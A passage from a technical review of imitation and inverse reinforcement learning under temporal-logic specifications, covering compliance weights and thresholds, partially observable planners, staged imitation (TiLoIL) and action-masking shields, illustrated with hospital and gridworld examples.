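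Case 3 adds the satisfaction term with μ = 0.01. The weight on f4 became almost as large as the weight on f1 and much larger than the others. The resulting policy completed the task with probability 0.999 on average over the starting cells, and 0.962 from the worst one. The policy improved in the upper right corner because the satisfaction term covers every initial state, including those no demonstration passed through. The whole grid also shares the weight on f4, so a penalty learned next to one red cell applies next to all of them.

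A weight of 0.01 can have more effect than its size suggests because it multiplies a sum over initial states. A grid of 100 cells has at most 100 initial states, so the satisfaction term adds at most 1 to the objective, as much as making the demonstrations e ≈ 2.7 times more probable. Values of μ from different experiments are not comparable without this kind of conversion.

Wen and colleagues also trained three times at each of several values of μ. The average satisfaction probability was very sensitive to μ, while the likelihood of the demonstrations hardly changed. They take this as confirmation that the extra term is necessary. The result also reflects the fact that every demonstration complied with the rules, so the learner could become more compliant in unvisited parts of the grid without contradicting any recorded action. When demonstrations conflict with the rules, as in the hospital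 example, increasing compliance makes the demonstrations less likely.

The designer cannot choose the satisfaction probability in advance, although the paper describes guaranteeing a quantitative level of satisfaction. The probability is known only after training, and it is exact for the assumed transition probabilities. A designer who needed 0.99 from every cell would have to raise μ and retrain until the worst cell reached it. Summing over initial states also lets high probabilities in some cells offset low ones in others, so the minimum needs a separate check.

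### Control theory and a robot trial

*Inverse Optimal Control with Regular Language Specifications* (Papusha, Wen and Topcu, 2018) poses a closely related problem in control theory terms. Optimal control is the problem of finding the inputs that minimise a known cost. The inverse problem, which Kalman posed in the 1960s, is to find the cost given optimal inputs. Papusha and colleagues add an automaton over state labels that the optimal trajectories must satisfy, and use it to derive an approximately optimal policy from finitely many demonstrations. Their example is also a grid, though they hope to extend the approach to systems with continuous states.

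*Automata theory meets approximate dynamic programming* (2016) had already presented a method for continuous systems with a known cost. It builds a product of the system and a specification automaton, then computes a controller on that product. For linear systems with co-safe rules, the computation reduces to a single semidefinite programme, a kind of convex optimisation problem.

The US Army Research Laboratory tried to move the 2017 method from the grid to its robot software. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)* (Lennon, 2021) describes the first year of that work, in a simulation of Camp Lejeune. The robot draws its own map as it drives and labels the terrain from camera images, so there was no ready-made grid. The team drove the robot around a region and then extracted a grid from its map. A grid for the simulated site might have 250 by 250 cells,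 so its product with a six-state automaton could have up to 375,000 states, compared with 600 in the original experiment.

The robot learned to prefer road to grass and to avoid the no-go areas the rules specified, but its learned behaviour was unreliable. Lennon could not tell whether the cause was uncertainty about the terrain or a failure to transfer what the robot had learned from one region to another. Both are plausible, because terrain labels could change as the robot moved, and the 2017 method produces a policy only for the environment in which it was trained. The laboratory's collaboration with Djeumou and colleagues addressed the uncertainty about terrain.

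### A compliance threshold under partial observation

Djeumou and colleagues model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot receives an observation z, which has probability O(z | s) in state s, and must act without knowing s. If two corridor cells produce the same observation, a policy based only on the current observation has the same action probabilities in both. The demonstrator may have seen more than the robot does, so the robot may be unable to copy decisions that depended on the extra information.

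Memory can help the policy distinguish places that look the same. The policy can include a finite-state controller, a small machine whose memory state changes with each observation and action. The method builds this memory into a product model, as it does with the specification automaton, and then looks for a policy that needs no further history.

In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Partial Information*, the shorter conference version, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022) explain that they use a threshold because requiring every run to comply makes no sense when observations are incomplete and movements are partly random. A robot that slips on one move in ten may break a rule whatever policy it follows.

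#### Visitation counts

The optimisation does not work with whole runs. It replaces them with visitation counts. Let c(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ, and let c(s, a) be the same count for visits at which the robot takes action a. The counts must satisfy a flow equation, in which visits to a state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere:

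$$c(s')=P_0(s')+\gamma\sum_s\sum_a T(s,a,s')\,c(s,a)$$

P₀ is the distribution of initial states. For any fixed reward, the expected total is the sum of c(s, a) times the reward for (s, a), which is linear in the counts. The discounted causal entropy, which the learner maximises, is

$$H=-\sum_s\sum_a c(s,a)\log\frac{c(s,a)}{c(s)}$$

This function is concave, so if the robot could observe the state, a standard solver could find the global maximum. Partial observation adds one more equation:

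$$c(s,a)=c(s)\sum_z O(z\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid z)$$

It ensures that the robot's actions depend only on what it observes. It also multiplies two unknowns, the count and the policy, which makes the problem nonconvex.

The method moves the feature-matching requirement into the objective. It starts from a uniform policy. In each iteration, it finds a policy with high entropy and high reward under the current reward weights, then compares that policy's average features with the demonstrators' and adjusts the weights. If the policy drives on gravel more than the demonstrators did, it lowers the weight on gravel.

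#### From formula to target states

To include a formula, the method builds the product of the POMDP and an automaton for the formula, then searches the product's graph for target states, from which the formula is satisfied with probability 1. For the hospital rule, the target states are the accepting states, and the satisfaction probability is again the probability of reaching one of them.

Discounted counts would understate the probability of satisfying the rule. With the method's discount factor of 0.999, a policy that always reaches a target after 100 steps would have a discounted count of about 0.905 instead of 1. The method therefore adds a second set of counts, which are undiscounted, and stops each run at its first target state so that no success counts twice. For a hospital robot that goes to H first with probability p and always delivers once sanitised, these counts are 1 at (J,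 q0), p at (J, q1), p at (W, accepting) and 1 − p at (W, fail). The count at (W, accepting) is the satisfaction probability.

#### Solving the problem in small steps

The nonconvex equation multiplies c(s) by the policy. The solver, which Djeumou and colleagues call SCPForward, replaces this product with a linear approximation around the previous solution. The approximation is close when the values change little, but it can be far off when they change a lot. Suppose a state's count c(s) was 2 and the probability of an action there was 0.5. If the new values are 2.2 and 0.6, the true product is 1.32 and the approximation gives 2 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 1.3. If they are 4 and 1, the true product is 4, but the approximation gives only 3.

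Approximating the entropy linearly as well turns each round into a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Each approximated equation gets a slack variable, which absorbs any mismatch and is heavily penalised in the objective, so that the programme always has a solution. A trust region keeps each new action probability between 1/ρ and ρ times its old value. The reported starting value, ρ = 1.01, allows a change of about one per cent.

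After each round, the solver checks the proposed policy by calculating its true counts from the flow equation, without the approximation. If the true objective has not fallen, the solver accepts the policy and multiplies ρ by 1.5. Otherwise it returns to the previous policy and divides ρ by 1.5. These settings cannot be right as published, because the first division would take ρ below 1 and leave no permissible policy. Anyone implementing the method from the text would need to scale the trust region differently.

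The verification step prevents approximation errors from accumulating, but Djeumou and colleagues claim only a locally optimal policy. They also note that their convergence result still allows the method to oscillate between several limit points.

#### The slack in the threshold

The satisfaction requirement has a slack variable too. The problem statement requires a satisfaction probability of at least λ. The linear programme requires

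$$\sum_{s\in\text{targets}}c_{\text{undiscounted}}(s)+\Gamma\ge\lambda,\qquad\Gamma\ge0$$

and subtracts βΓ from the objective, where β is a positive penalty. A policy with a satisfaction probability of 0.7 can thus pass a threshold of 0.9 with Γ = 0.2. The verification step applies the same penalty to the true shortfall. The hard constraint in the problem statement has become a penalised one in the algorithm.

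Slack is needed because the first policy is uniform and may be far from compliant, and the trust region prevents the solver from reaching λ in one round. Without slack, the programme would have no solution and the search could not begin. In some environments, no policy reaches λ, and slack lets the solver return a policy that falls short.

The penalty still differs from Wen and colleagues' satisfaction term because it disappears once the policy's satisfaction probability reaches λ, so it gives no incentive to exceed λ. If β is large enough, the best policy may meet the threshold exactly. The conference version uses β = 10 throughout, so a shortfall of 0.1 lowers the objective by 1. How much this matters depends on the scale of the learned reward. The verification step already calculates the true satisfaction probability, so a user can compare it with λ at the end and reject a policy that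 falls short.

### Results under partial observation

In the maze benchmark, the robot must leave a maze of 14 cells, two of which are bad. It senses only the walls around it, so six of the cells look identical, and it slips with probability 0.1. The rule is to always avoid the bad cells, with λ = 0.9. Djeumou and colleagues compare learning from a demonstrator who sees the full state with learning from one whose view is limited. Seeing the full state raises the demonstrator's average reward only slightly, from 47.83 to 48.22.

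Without the rule, switching to the demonstrator with the full view reduced the learner's reward by 57 per cent when its policy had no memory and by 18 per cent when it had ten memory states. With the rule, the switch had almost no effect.

Other benchmarks in the longer version suggest when a rule helps. In one, the robot must reach an exit without being detected by two patrols whose routes it does not know. The rule requires the probability that it stays undetected until it exits to be above 0.98. The learner failed without this rule and found an optimal policy with it. In another, the robot must intercept a player trying to escape, and the rule made no difference. Djeumou and colleagues explain that the reward features could already express this whole task and that the robot needed no memory.

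Separate tests compared SCPForward with SARSOP, an established POMDP solver, using a known reward and no demonstrations. The table gives average reward and computing time for some of these tests, with a time limit of 3,600 seconds.

| Problem | SCPForward | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, no memory in the policy | 39.24 in 0.1 s | 47.83 in 0.24 s |
| Maze, ten memory states | 46.32 in 2.04 s | not applicable |
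| Pursuit game with slips, 2,081 states | 96.79 in 26 s | 95.28 in 3,600 s |
| Pursuit game, 36,361 states | 94.97 in 3,600 s | no policy in time |

SARSOP tracks a belief over all states, which works very well on small problems but requires a lot of computation on large ones. SCPForward is therefore mainly useful for larger problems, although it also used its full hour on the largest pursuit game.

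The most realistic test used a simulated Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled ground robot, in a village built with the Unity game engine. The model had 3,350 states and 944 observations. The robot could see four grid cells in each direction and identified terrain correctly with probability 0.9. An operator recorded ten demonstrations of driving to a waypoint, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel but often crossing gravel. The rule was ¬gravel U goal, with λ = 0.9.

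This rule requires the robot to reach the goal, because "until" is satisfied only if the goal is eventually reached. Djeumou and colleagues remark that the rule does not necessarily require this, only that the robot stay off gravel if it does reach the goal. But their constraint counts arrivals at target states, so a robot that parked safely on the grass would violate it.

The learner with the rule reached the goal without touching gravel, from starting points not used in the demonstrations, while the learner without the rule drove on gravel. The paper also reports a 294 per cent difference in total reward in favour of the learner without the rule, which contradicts the rest of the account and is probably a mistake. The main results for both the maze and the robot are rewards, which do not show that the final satisfaction probability was above 0.9. The slack variable would have allowed a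 lower one.

The method also needs known transition and observation probabilities, and Djeumou and colleagues list removing this requirement as future work. Later research has often combined temporal logic with reinforcement learning, where the agent can learn by trial and error. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) present formal specifications as an alternative to hand-designed rewards, which can be tedious to write and prone to error. *Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2025) still uses demonstrations, which it combines with rules for endless tasks. Scale remains a difficulty, and Shah (2026) writes in *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* that combining high-level reasoning with low-level control is still hard for learned robot policies.

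### Weight and threshold in the hospital

The hospital example makes it possible to compare μ and λ directly. Let p again be the probability of choosing H at (J, q0), and suppose the robot always delivers once it has sanitised, as in the demonstrations. The satisfaction probability is then p. Eight demonstrators chose H at (J, q0) and two chose W, so the log-likelihood is 8 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p). With a trade-off weight, the learner maximises

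$$8\ln p+2\ln(1-p)+\mu p$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 10p − 8 = μp(1 − p). For μ = 10 this simplifies to p² = 0.8, so p ≈ 0.894. With a hard threshold of λ = 0.9, the learner maximises only the log-likelihood, over policies with p ≥ 0.9. Since the likelihood falls as p rises above 0.8, the solution is p = 0.9.

| Objective | p | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.8 | −5.00 |
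| μ = 1 | 0.815 | −5.01 |
| μ = 10 | 0.894 | −5.39 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.9 | −5.45 |
| μ = 100 | 0.982 | −8.13 |

Raising compliance from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the ten recorded choices about 1.56 times less probable, which is a modest reduction. The reduction grows quickly as p approaches 1, because the two choices that conflict with the rule become much less probable. A weight of 11.1 would give the same policy as λ = 0.9, while p = 0.99 would require a weight of about 192.

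On a fixed set of demonstrations, then, a designer could get the same result with either μ or λ, but the two behave differently when the data change. With a hundred demonstrations and again one conflict in five, the likelihood would count ten times as much, and μ = 10 would give only p = 0.815. With ten demonstrations and five conflicts, μ = 10 would give p ≈ 0.707. In both cases, λ = 0.9 would still give p = 0.9. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of demonstrations would correct for the size of the dataset, but not for the share of conflicts.

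This makes λ the more natural choice when somebody outside the project sets the requirement, such as a hospital that tolerates one unsanitised delivery in ten. The weight μ is easier to use when nobody knows what is achievable. If a faulty door sent the robot into the ward unsanitised on 15 per cent of runs, no policy could satisfy λ = 0.9, but every μ would still define a best compromise. Djeumou and colleagues say their method could also search for the best λ.

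If we allow slack by replacing the hard threshold with a penalty of 10 times the shortfall, the learner again stops at p ≈ 0.894, because below the threshold this penalty has the same slope as the term 10p. A multiplier of at least about 11.1 would bring p up to 0.9.

That calculation uses likelihood as the measure of fit. Feature matching, which Djeumou and colleagues use, can undermine the penalty completely. Suppose the only feature is 1 when the robot sanitises before entering the ward and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrators average 0.8. Matching requires p = 0.8, but the rule requires p ≥ 0.9. With a hard threshold, the policy stays at 0.9 and the mismatch stays at 0.1, so each adjustment lowers the feature's weight further, without limit.

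With slack and β = 10, the weight stops falling at ln 4 − 10, or about −8.6. The learned reward then cancels most of the penalty, leaving sanitising with a net advantage of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives p = 0.8. The features match, and the robot breaks the rule as often as the demonstrators did. A larger β would not help, because the weight would fall further and offset the increase.

The failure may not appear in a short training run, because the policy stays at 0.9 while the weight is above about −7.8 and would seem to meet the threshold. The failure also requires a reward feature that can express the violation. The Warthog experiment had one, since gravel was both a reward feature and the subject of the rule, and the demonstrators often drove on it. The published trajectories still avoid gravel, so the effect did not dominate there. A designer could prevent the failure by keeping such features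 out of the reward, or by limiting how far their weights can fall and setting β well above that limit.

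## Dividing demonstrations into stages with the automaton

The trade-off weight and the compliance threshold both apply to the satisfaction probability, which does not measure partial progress. The specification automaton also tracks how far each run got, so a learner can use it to divide demonstrations into stages and learn each stage separately. This is especially useful for tasks that never end.

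### Endless rules and finite recordings

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must walk between a coffee room (A) and an office (B) forever. If we add a forbidden area (C), the rule becomes "visit A and B forever, never C", or GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G¬c in LTL. GF a, "always eventually a", means that a happens infinitely often.

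An automaton for this rule waits for a, then for b, passes through an accepting state and starts again. If c happens at any point, it moves to a fail state. Each visit to an accepting state means that the robot has completed one more round, not that it has fulfilled the rule. The rule requires infinitely many such visits, but every demonstration is finite.

More data does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot strays into C on one round in a million. It has a 99 per cent chance of completing 10,000 rounds without an accident, but over an endless run it will enter C with probability 1. Its satisfaction probability is therefore 0, whereas it would be 1 if the accident were impossible. Voloshin, Le and colleagues point out that we cannot verify an LTL formula, even with infinite data from a simulator, without knowing a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability.

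### Limit-deterministic Büchi automata

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. A deterministic automaton is enough for the A-and-B rule. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG y, "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there", because the labels read so far never determine whether the robot will leave yellow again.

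A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one sequence of transition choices leads to acceptance. In a random environment, the right choice may depend on chance events that have not happened yet, which a policy cannot use to make its decision. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts nondeterminism to an initial part and is deterministic after any accepting state.

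Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe such an automaton for FG y. It has three states:

- State 0 is the start. The automaton can stay there whatever the robot does, or jump to state 1 without reading a label.
- State 1 is accepting. The automaton remains there as long as the robot is in yellow.
- State 2 is the fail state, which the automaton enters from state 1 if the robot leaves yellow.

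In the product, the jump is an extra action that changes the automaton state without moving the robot. The policy chooses when to jump. If it jumps too early and the robot then leaves yellow, the run fails permanently.

*Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) constructs an automaton of this kind from any LTL formula. The automaton's jump is a guess about which "always" parts of the formula will hold from then on, and the deterministic part checks the guess. In general, such automata can only be used to check whether a rule holds with probability 1, but the ones from this construction also give the correct maximum satisfaction probability. In the worst case, their size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

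With jumps, a demonstration may have more than one lifted version. A recording that ends with ten steps in yellow is compatible with a jump at any of those steps, and the demonstrator's actions don't show which is right.

### Rewards for accepting visits

Giving an agent a reward of 1 at each accepting visit can favour the wrong policy for an endless rule when rewards are discounted in the ordinary way. Voloshin, Verma and Yue consider a choice between two actions. One always reaches an accepting state and then returns to it every second step. The other either gets stuck forever or reaches an accepting state and revisits it at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the risky action has the higher expected return whenever its chance of success is above about 0.503, although the safe one always satisfies the rule.

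Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount only at accepting visits. The first visit is worth 1, the next γ and the one after that γ², however many steps lie between them. A run that satisfies the rule has a return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. If V is the expected return of a policy, P its satisfaction probability and O the average number of accepting visits in its failed runs, then

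$$\big|(1-\gamma)V-P\big|\le O\,\ln\frac1\gamma$$

The error is small if failing runs fail early. But a robot that enters the forbidden area on one round in a thousand completes 999 rounds on average before it fails. With γ = 0.99, its (1 − γ)V is about 0.91, although its satisfaction probability is 0. Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers (1 − γ)V to about 0.09.

These rewards are also sparse, because an agent that explores at random may never complete a round. Voloshin, Verma and Yue make more use of each experience by recalculating what the automaton would have done from each of its other states. The agent can then learn from a trip to the red zone what to do after visiting yellow, even if it has not yet visited yellow. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) rewards each step along a cycle of automaton states that includes an accepting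 one. If there are several such cycles, its method, CyclER, uses the one along which the agent progressed furthest. Neither approach uses demonstrations.

### Imitation that restarts at accepting states

*Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Zining Fan and He Zhu, NeurIPS 2025) uses demonstrations to guide the agent between visits to accepting states. Its method, TiLoIL, builds on adversarial imitation, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. Adversarial imitation alternates between training a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the agent's and training a policy to reach states that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. TiLoIL's basic reward for a state s is tanh f(s), where f(s) is the discriminator's score, so the reward lies between −1 and 1.

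The policy acts in the product of the environment and the automaton, but the discriminator receives only the environment state. Fan and Zhu left out the automaton state so that the discriminator could not use it as a shortcut to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behavior. The demonstrations also omit actions, which makes them easier to collect and means it doesn't matter that demonstrators never take jumps.

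Applying this reward directly to an endless task can make the agent stay near an accepting state instead of passing through it and starting another round. The states near an accepting state get high rewards because, early in training, they occur almost only in the demonstrations.

TiLoIL therefore cuts every demonstration and every run of the agent at each accepting visit. Each segment is a separate attempt to reach an accepting state from wherever the robot is, so a demonstration of one round can guide every later round. The cut also changes how the agent learns its action values Q. The target for a step from (s, b), where b is the automaton state, is

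$$\hat y=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } b \text{ is accepting}\\[2ex] R(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'}\big[Q(s',b',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s',b')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here R is the learned reward, and the term with α encourages varied actions. The value 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. If we ignore the α term and take γ = 0.99, staying next to an accepting state for a reward of 0.9 per step gives a return of 90. Reaching the accepting state in five steps at the same reward gives 99.5, so the agent gets a higher return by moving on.

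This target is deliberately too high, because it treats each accepting visit as if the endless task had already succeeded. Fan and Zhu prove that the overestimate shrinks at least as fast as γᵏ, where k is the number of steps to acceptance, and conclude that it has little effect on early states. With γ = 0.99, however, the bound still allows 60 per cent of the maximum error 50 steps before acceptance.

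### A discriminator for each automaton state

A single discriminator gives little guidance about the intermediate steps of a long round. TiLoIL therefore trains a separate discriminator for each automaton state other than the accepting and fail states. In one test task, the agent must repeatedly visit a red, a yellow and a green zone and never enter a blue one. The automaton has one state for each zone the agent must reach next, first red, then yellow, then green. TiLoIL sorts the agent's segments by how far they progressed and trains three discriminators on them.

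| Automaton is waiting for | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Segments that got at least as far as red | Segments that did not reach red, or entered blue |
| Yellow | Segments that got at least as far as yellow | Segments that got no further than red, or entered blue |
| Green | Segments that completed the round | Segments that got no further than yellow, or entered blue |

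The demonstrations are positive examples for all three. Because the agent's own successes are positive examples too, the method can work with few demonstrations.

The order of these stages comes from the automaton. The published formula, GF(y ∧ XF(g ∧ XF r)) ∧ G¬b, requires infinitely many visits to yellow, green and red, but in no particular order, because a robot that keeps returning to all three zones will always eventually visit green after yellow and red after that. A robot that circles in the opposite direction to the automaton's order therefore also satisfies the rule, but it makes only one accepting visit every two laps, so its return would look worse than that of a robot that follows the automaton's order.

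The staged reward combines the discriminator's score with the stage:

$$R(s,b)=\frac{k(b)+\beta\tanh f_b(s)}{N(b)}$$

Here k(b) is the length of the longest path without repeated states from the automaton's initial state to b, and N(b) is the length of the longest such path that passes through b and ends in an accepting state. In the three-zone task, k is 0, 1 and 2 for the three stages, and N is 3.

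Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the numerator is always less than k + β in stage k and more than k + 1 − β in the next stage. Any β below ½ makes k + 1 − β larger than k + β, so the later stage always has the higher reward. Fan and Zhu use β = ⅓, which gives rewards from −0.11 to 0.11 while the automaton waits for red, from 0.22 to 0.44 while it waits for yellow, and from 0.56 to 0.78 while it waits for green. With β = 0.6, the best state in the red stage could earn 0.2 and the worst in the yellow stage 0.13, so the agent might learn to stay in the red stage.

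The scaling by N also suits the fixed target at accepting states, because an agent that stayed in the green stage forever would earn at most 0.78 per step, or 78 in total for γ = 0.99, compared with 100 for completing the round.

### Results on nine tasks

Fan and Zhu's main comparison covers nine simulated tasks. Four are cyclic: a grid world with four zones around an obstacle, the red-yellow-green task, a car on a circular track (Carlo), and a two-legged robot that must keep doing front flips (Cheetah Flip). In the fifth, a point must reach a yellow zone and stay there. The other four use a four-legged robot (Doggo) and a robot arm (Fetch). Each robot has one task where it must reach a target without straying and one where it must complete several steps in order.

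TiLoIL used five demonstrations per task. In the cyclic tasks, each demonstration contained at most two visits to accepting states. To produce the demonstrations, Fan and Zhu designed a detailed reward for each stage, trained a policy on it, ran these policies in sequence and kept the runs that reached accepting states. This was a convenient way to get clean data, but it required the kind of reward design that temporal logic is meant to avoid, and the results don't show how well the method works on demonstrations recorded from people.

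Three of the baselines learn from the rule without demonstrations: CyclER, the replay method of Voloshin, Verma and Yue, and DRL2, which uses the automaton to direct exploration. The others are imitation methods: behaviour cloning, adversarial imitation in its original form (GAIL), and two alternatives, PWIL and SQIL. Fan and Zhu averaged the results over ten random seeds and report that TiLoIL learned faster and outperformed the baselines. In the driving task, it completed three to four rounds in 500 steps, while the baselines struggled to finish one. Because the first three methods had no demonstrations, comparing TiLoIL with them mainly shows that demonstrations help. The comparison with the imitation methods is a better test of the staging.

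Fan and Zhu ran two ablations, one without segmentation and one with a single discriminator for all stages. Without segmentation, the agent could not solve Carlo or Cheetah Flip. They omitted this ablation for the Doggo and Fetch tasks, where segmentation makes little difference because the automaton stays in its accepting state once it gets there. Separate discriminators for each stage made learning more efficient in every task tested except Cheetah Flip, where a single discriminator did extremely well. They attribute this to the positive examples for the staged discriminators, which included runs in which the robot barely managed to stand on its back legs. The agent sometimes learned to do just that, without enough momentum for the rest of the flip. The automaton counts a stage as complete as soon as the right label appears, even if the robot is then badly placed for the next stage.

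More demonstrations made little difference, apart from some effect on Cheetah Flip and on a task in which the arm lines up three cubes. In another task, the point could go through either red or yellow on its way to green. With TiLoIL, its route depended on where it started, whereas with the replay method it always went through yellow, even when it started near red. The two methods had similar returns despite this difference.

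All these returns use eventual discounting and are only a proxy for the satisfaction probability, which Fan and Zhu consider intractable to compute over an infinite horizon. Three or four completed rounds are not evidence that a car will keep driving safely forever. A policy that samples its actions at random may also have a small chance of entering the forbidden zone in each round, in which case its satisfaction probability is 0. We also cannot use the formula above to convert the published returns into probabilities. The plots for Doggo extend to 400, but the return cannot exceed 100 with the listed discount factor of 0.99, so the evaluation probably used a different factor or none.

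More recent work reduces what the demonstrations must contain. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* needs demonstrations of individual behaviours only, whereas TiLoIL learns from demonstrations that reach an accepting state.

### Visit counts and the order of events

Fan and Zhu justify imitation as a route to compliance with a theorem. For two policies π₁ and π₂ and any LTL formula φ, it states that

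$$\big|P(\pi_1\models\varphi)-P(\pi_2\models\varphi)\big|\le 2D_{TV},\qquad D_{TV}=\tfrac12\int\big|\rho_1(\tau)-\rho_2(\tau)\big|\,d\tau$$

where τ is a whole trajectory and ρ is its probability density under each policy. The distance D_TV is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. The inequality is therefore true, and it would hold even without the factor of 2.

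For endless tasks, though, the bound is rarely informative. If the imitator turns left on 51 per cent of rounds and the demonstrator on 50 per cent, an observer could tell with certainty from an endless recording which of them produced it. The distance is then 1, so the bound allows any difference in compliance. Fan and Zhu acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply in practice, because nobody can record infinitely long demonstrations.

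Even if the demonstrations were long enough, there would be another problem. The theorem's ρ is called an occupancy measure, which usually means how often a policy visits each state or takes each action there, but the proof uses the distribution over whole trajectories. TiLoIL's discriminator works on single states, so at best it can match how often the agent visits each one. Matching visit frequencies is a weaker condition because it ignores the order of events.

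The invented hospital shows how much weaker it is. A compliant expert always goes J-H-J-W. The 50/50 plain clone matches this expert in every expected count, not just in sanitiser visits:

| Per run, without discounting | Compliant expert | 50/50 clone |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to J | 2 | 2 |
| Visits to H | 1 | 1 |
| Visits to W | 1 | 1 |
| Moves from J to H | 1 | 1 |
| Moves from J to W | 1 | 1 |
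| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.5 |

A discriminator that receives single states, or states with actions, cannot distinguish the two policies. Its best score is the same everywhere, so the clone gets no signal to improve. Discounting barely helps, since with γ = 0.99 the expert's discounted number of visits to H is 0.99 and the clone's is 0.97. The two policies differ much more over whole trajectories. The clone goes J-H-J-W only a quarter of the time, so D_TV is 0.75.

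TiLoIL fixes this case by using the automaton. Its policy works on the product, where only a delivery after sanitising reaches the accepting state, which has a target value of 100. Going to H from (J, q0) and then delivering is worth at least 97, even with the lowest discriminator scores, while going to W leads to the fail state. The agent therefore learns to sanitise first, but the incentive comes from the automaton and would exist even if the discriminator had learned nothing.

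Staging does not guarantee that the agent can continue after an accepting visit, because the target at that visit is the same whatever follows. Suppose a robot can reach B through an open corridor or by a shorter route through a door that locks behind it. If it takes the shorter route, it can never return to A, but both routes end with a value of 100, so it may choose the shorter one. Under eventual discounting, a single accepting visit would have a value of 1 and an endless series a value of 100.

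Discounting within a segment can also favour speed over safety. Assume γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.3 per step before acceptance, and nothing after a failure. A safe route of 100 steps is then worth about 56, while a route of ten steps with a 20 per cent chance of failing at the start is worth about 75. The agent would choose the short route, even though taking it on every round will eventually lead to failure. The learned reward may favour the safe route if the demonstrators took it, but it may not outweigh the difference.

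Finally, Fan and Zhu assume that at least one policy both imitates the demonstrations as well as possible and satisfies the formula. With all ten hospital demonstrations, no such policy exists, because exact imitation means going to H first with probability 0.8 and the rule requires probability 1. The published TiLoIL algorithm also stores every demonstration as a run that reached acceptance, without checking it against the automaton, so a recording of J-W would become a positive example for every discriminator.

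Fan and Zhu say that the method is not designed for suboptimal demonstrations, which they leave to future work. But the conference slides for *Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* describe the goal as using suboptimal demonstrations that visit accepting states once or twice. In the slides, "suboptimal" probably means that the recordings are short, since every demonstration in the experiments came from a run that had reached an accepting state.

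## Restricting a cloned policy's actions while it runs

A designer can also restrict a cloned policy's choice of action at each step without retraining it, so the rule can change from one run to the next. This requires the specification automaton, the current label and some way to predict where each action leads.

### Masking

A mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to 1. If π is the clone, y = (s, q) a product state and A(y) the set of actions that the mask allows there, the masked policy is

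$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid y)=\frac{\pi(a\mid y)}{\sum_{b\in A(y)}\pi(b\mid y)}\quad\text{for } a\in A(y),\text{ and } 0\text{ otherwise}$$

The simplest mask forbids any action that could take the automaton to the fail state in one step. In the invented hospital, the product clone trained on all ten demonstrations chooses W at (J, q0) with probability 0.2. The mask removes W, so the probability of H and the satisfaction probability both rise from 0.8 to 1.

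The mask makes the plain clone comply too, because the program that applies the mask tracks the automaton state even if the clone does not receive it. But the mask changes nothing once the robot has sanitised. The plain clone trained on all ten demonstrations still acts without the automaton state, so it returns to H with probability 8/18 and visits the sanitiser 1.8 times per run on average, while the compliant demonstrators went once.

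Reinforcement learning researchers call such a filter a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presented an algorithm that builds shields from temporal-logic specifications for agents that learn by trial and error. The shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, but it does not depend on how the learner works internally, so the same method also suits a cloned policy.

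*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a pre-shield, which masks forbidden actions before the policy chooses, from a post-shield, which replaces a forbidden action afterwards. Whether the two affect a cloned policy differently depends on how the post-shield picks the replacement. For example, a clone might give a forbidden action probability 0.5 and two allowed actions 0.4 and 0.1. A post-shield that redraws until it gets an allowed action changes the allowed probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, as a mask does. One that always substitutes the second allowed action changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, so the robot most often takes the action that the demonstrators took least often.

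### Dead ends

Looking one step ahead is often not enough. Suppose the hospital also has a one-way service corridor, C, which leads from J into the ward and has an empty label. An unsanitised robot that enters C is in (C, q0). Since q0 is not the fail state, the one-step mask allows the move. But the only way out of C is into the ward, which the mask forbids, so the robot has no action left.

The remedy is to work backwards to find the pairs from which compliance is still possible. If moves are deterministic, a program starts with the accepting pairs and repeatedly adds every pair from which some action leads into the set. Here it starts with (W, accepting). The first round adds (J, q1) and (C, q1), the second adds (H, q1) and the third adds (J, q0). Further rounds add nothing, so (C, q0) is a dead end. A mask that allows only actions leading into this set stops the unsanitised robot from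 entering C. It also always leaves the robot an action, because a pair is added only if some action leads from it into the set.

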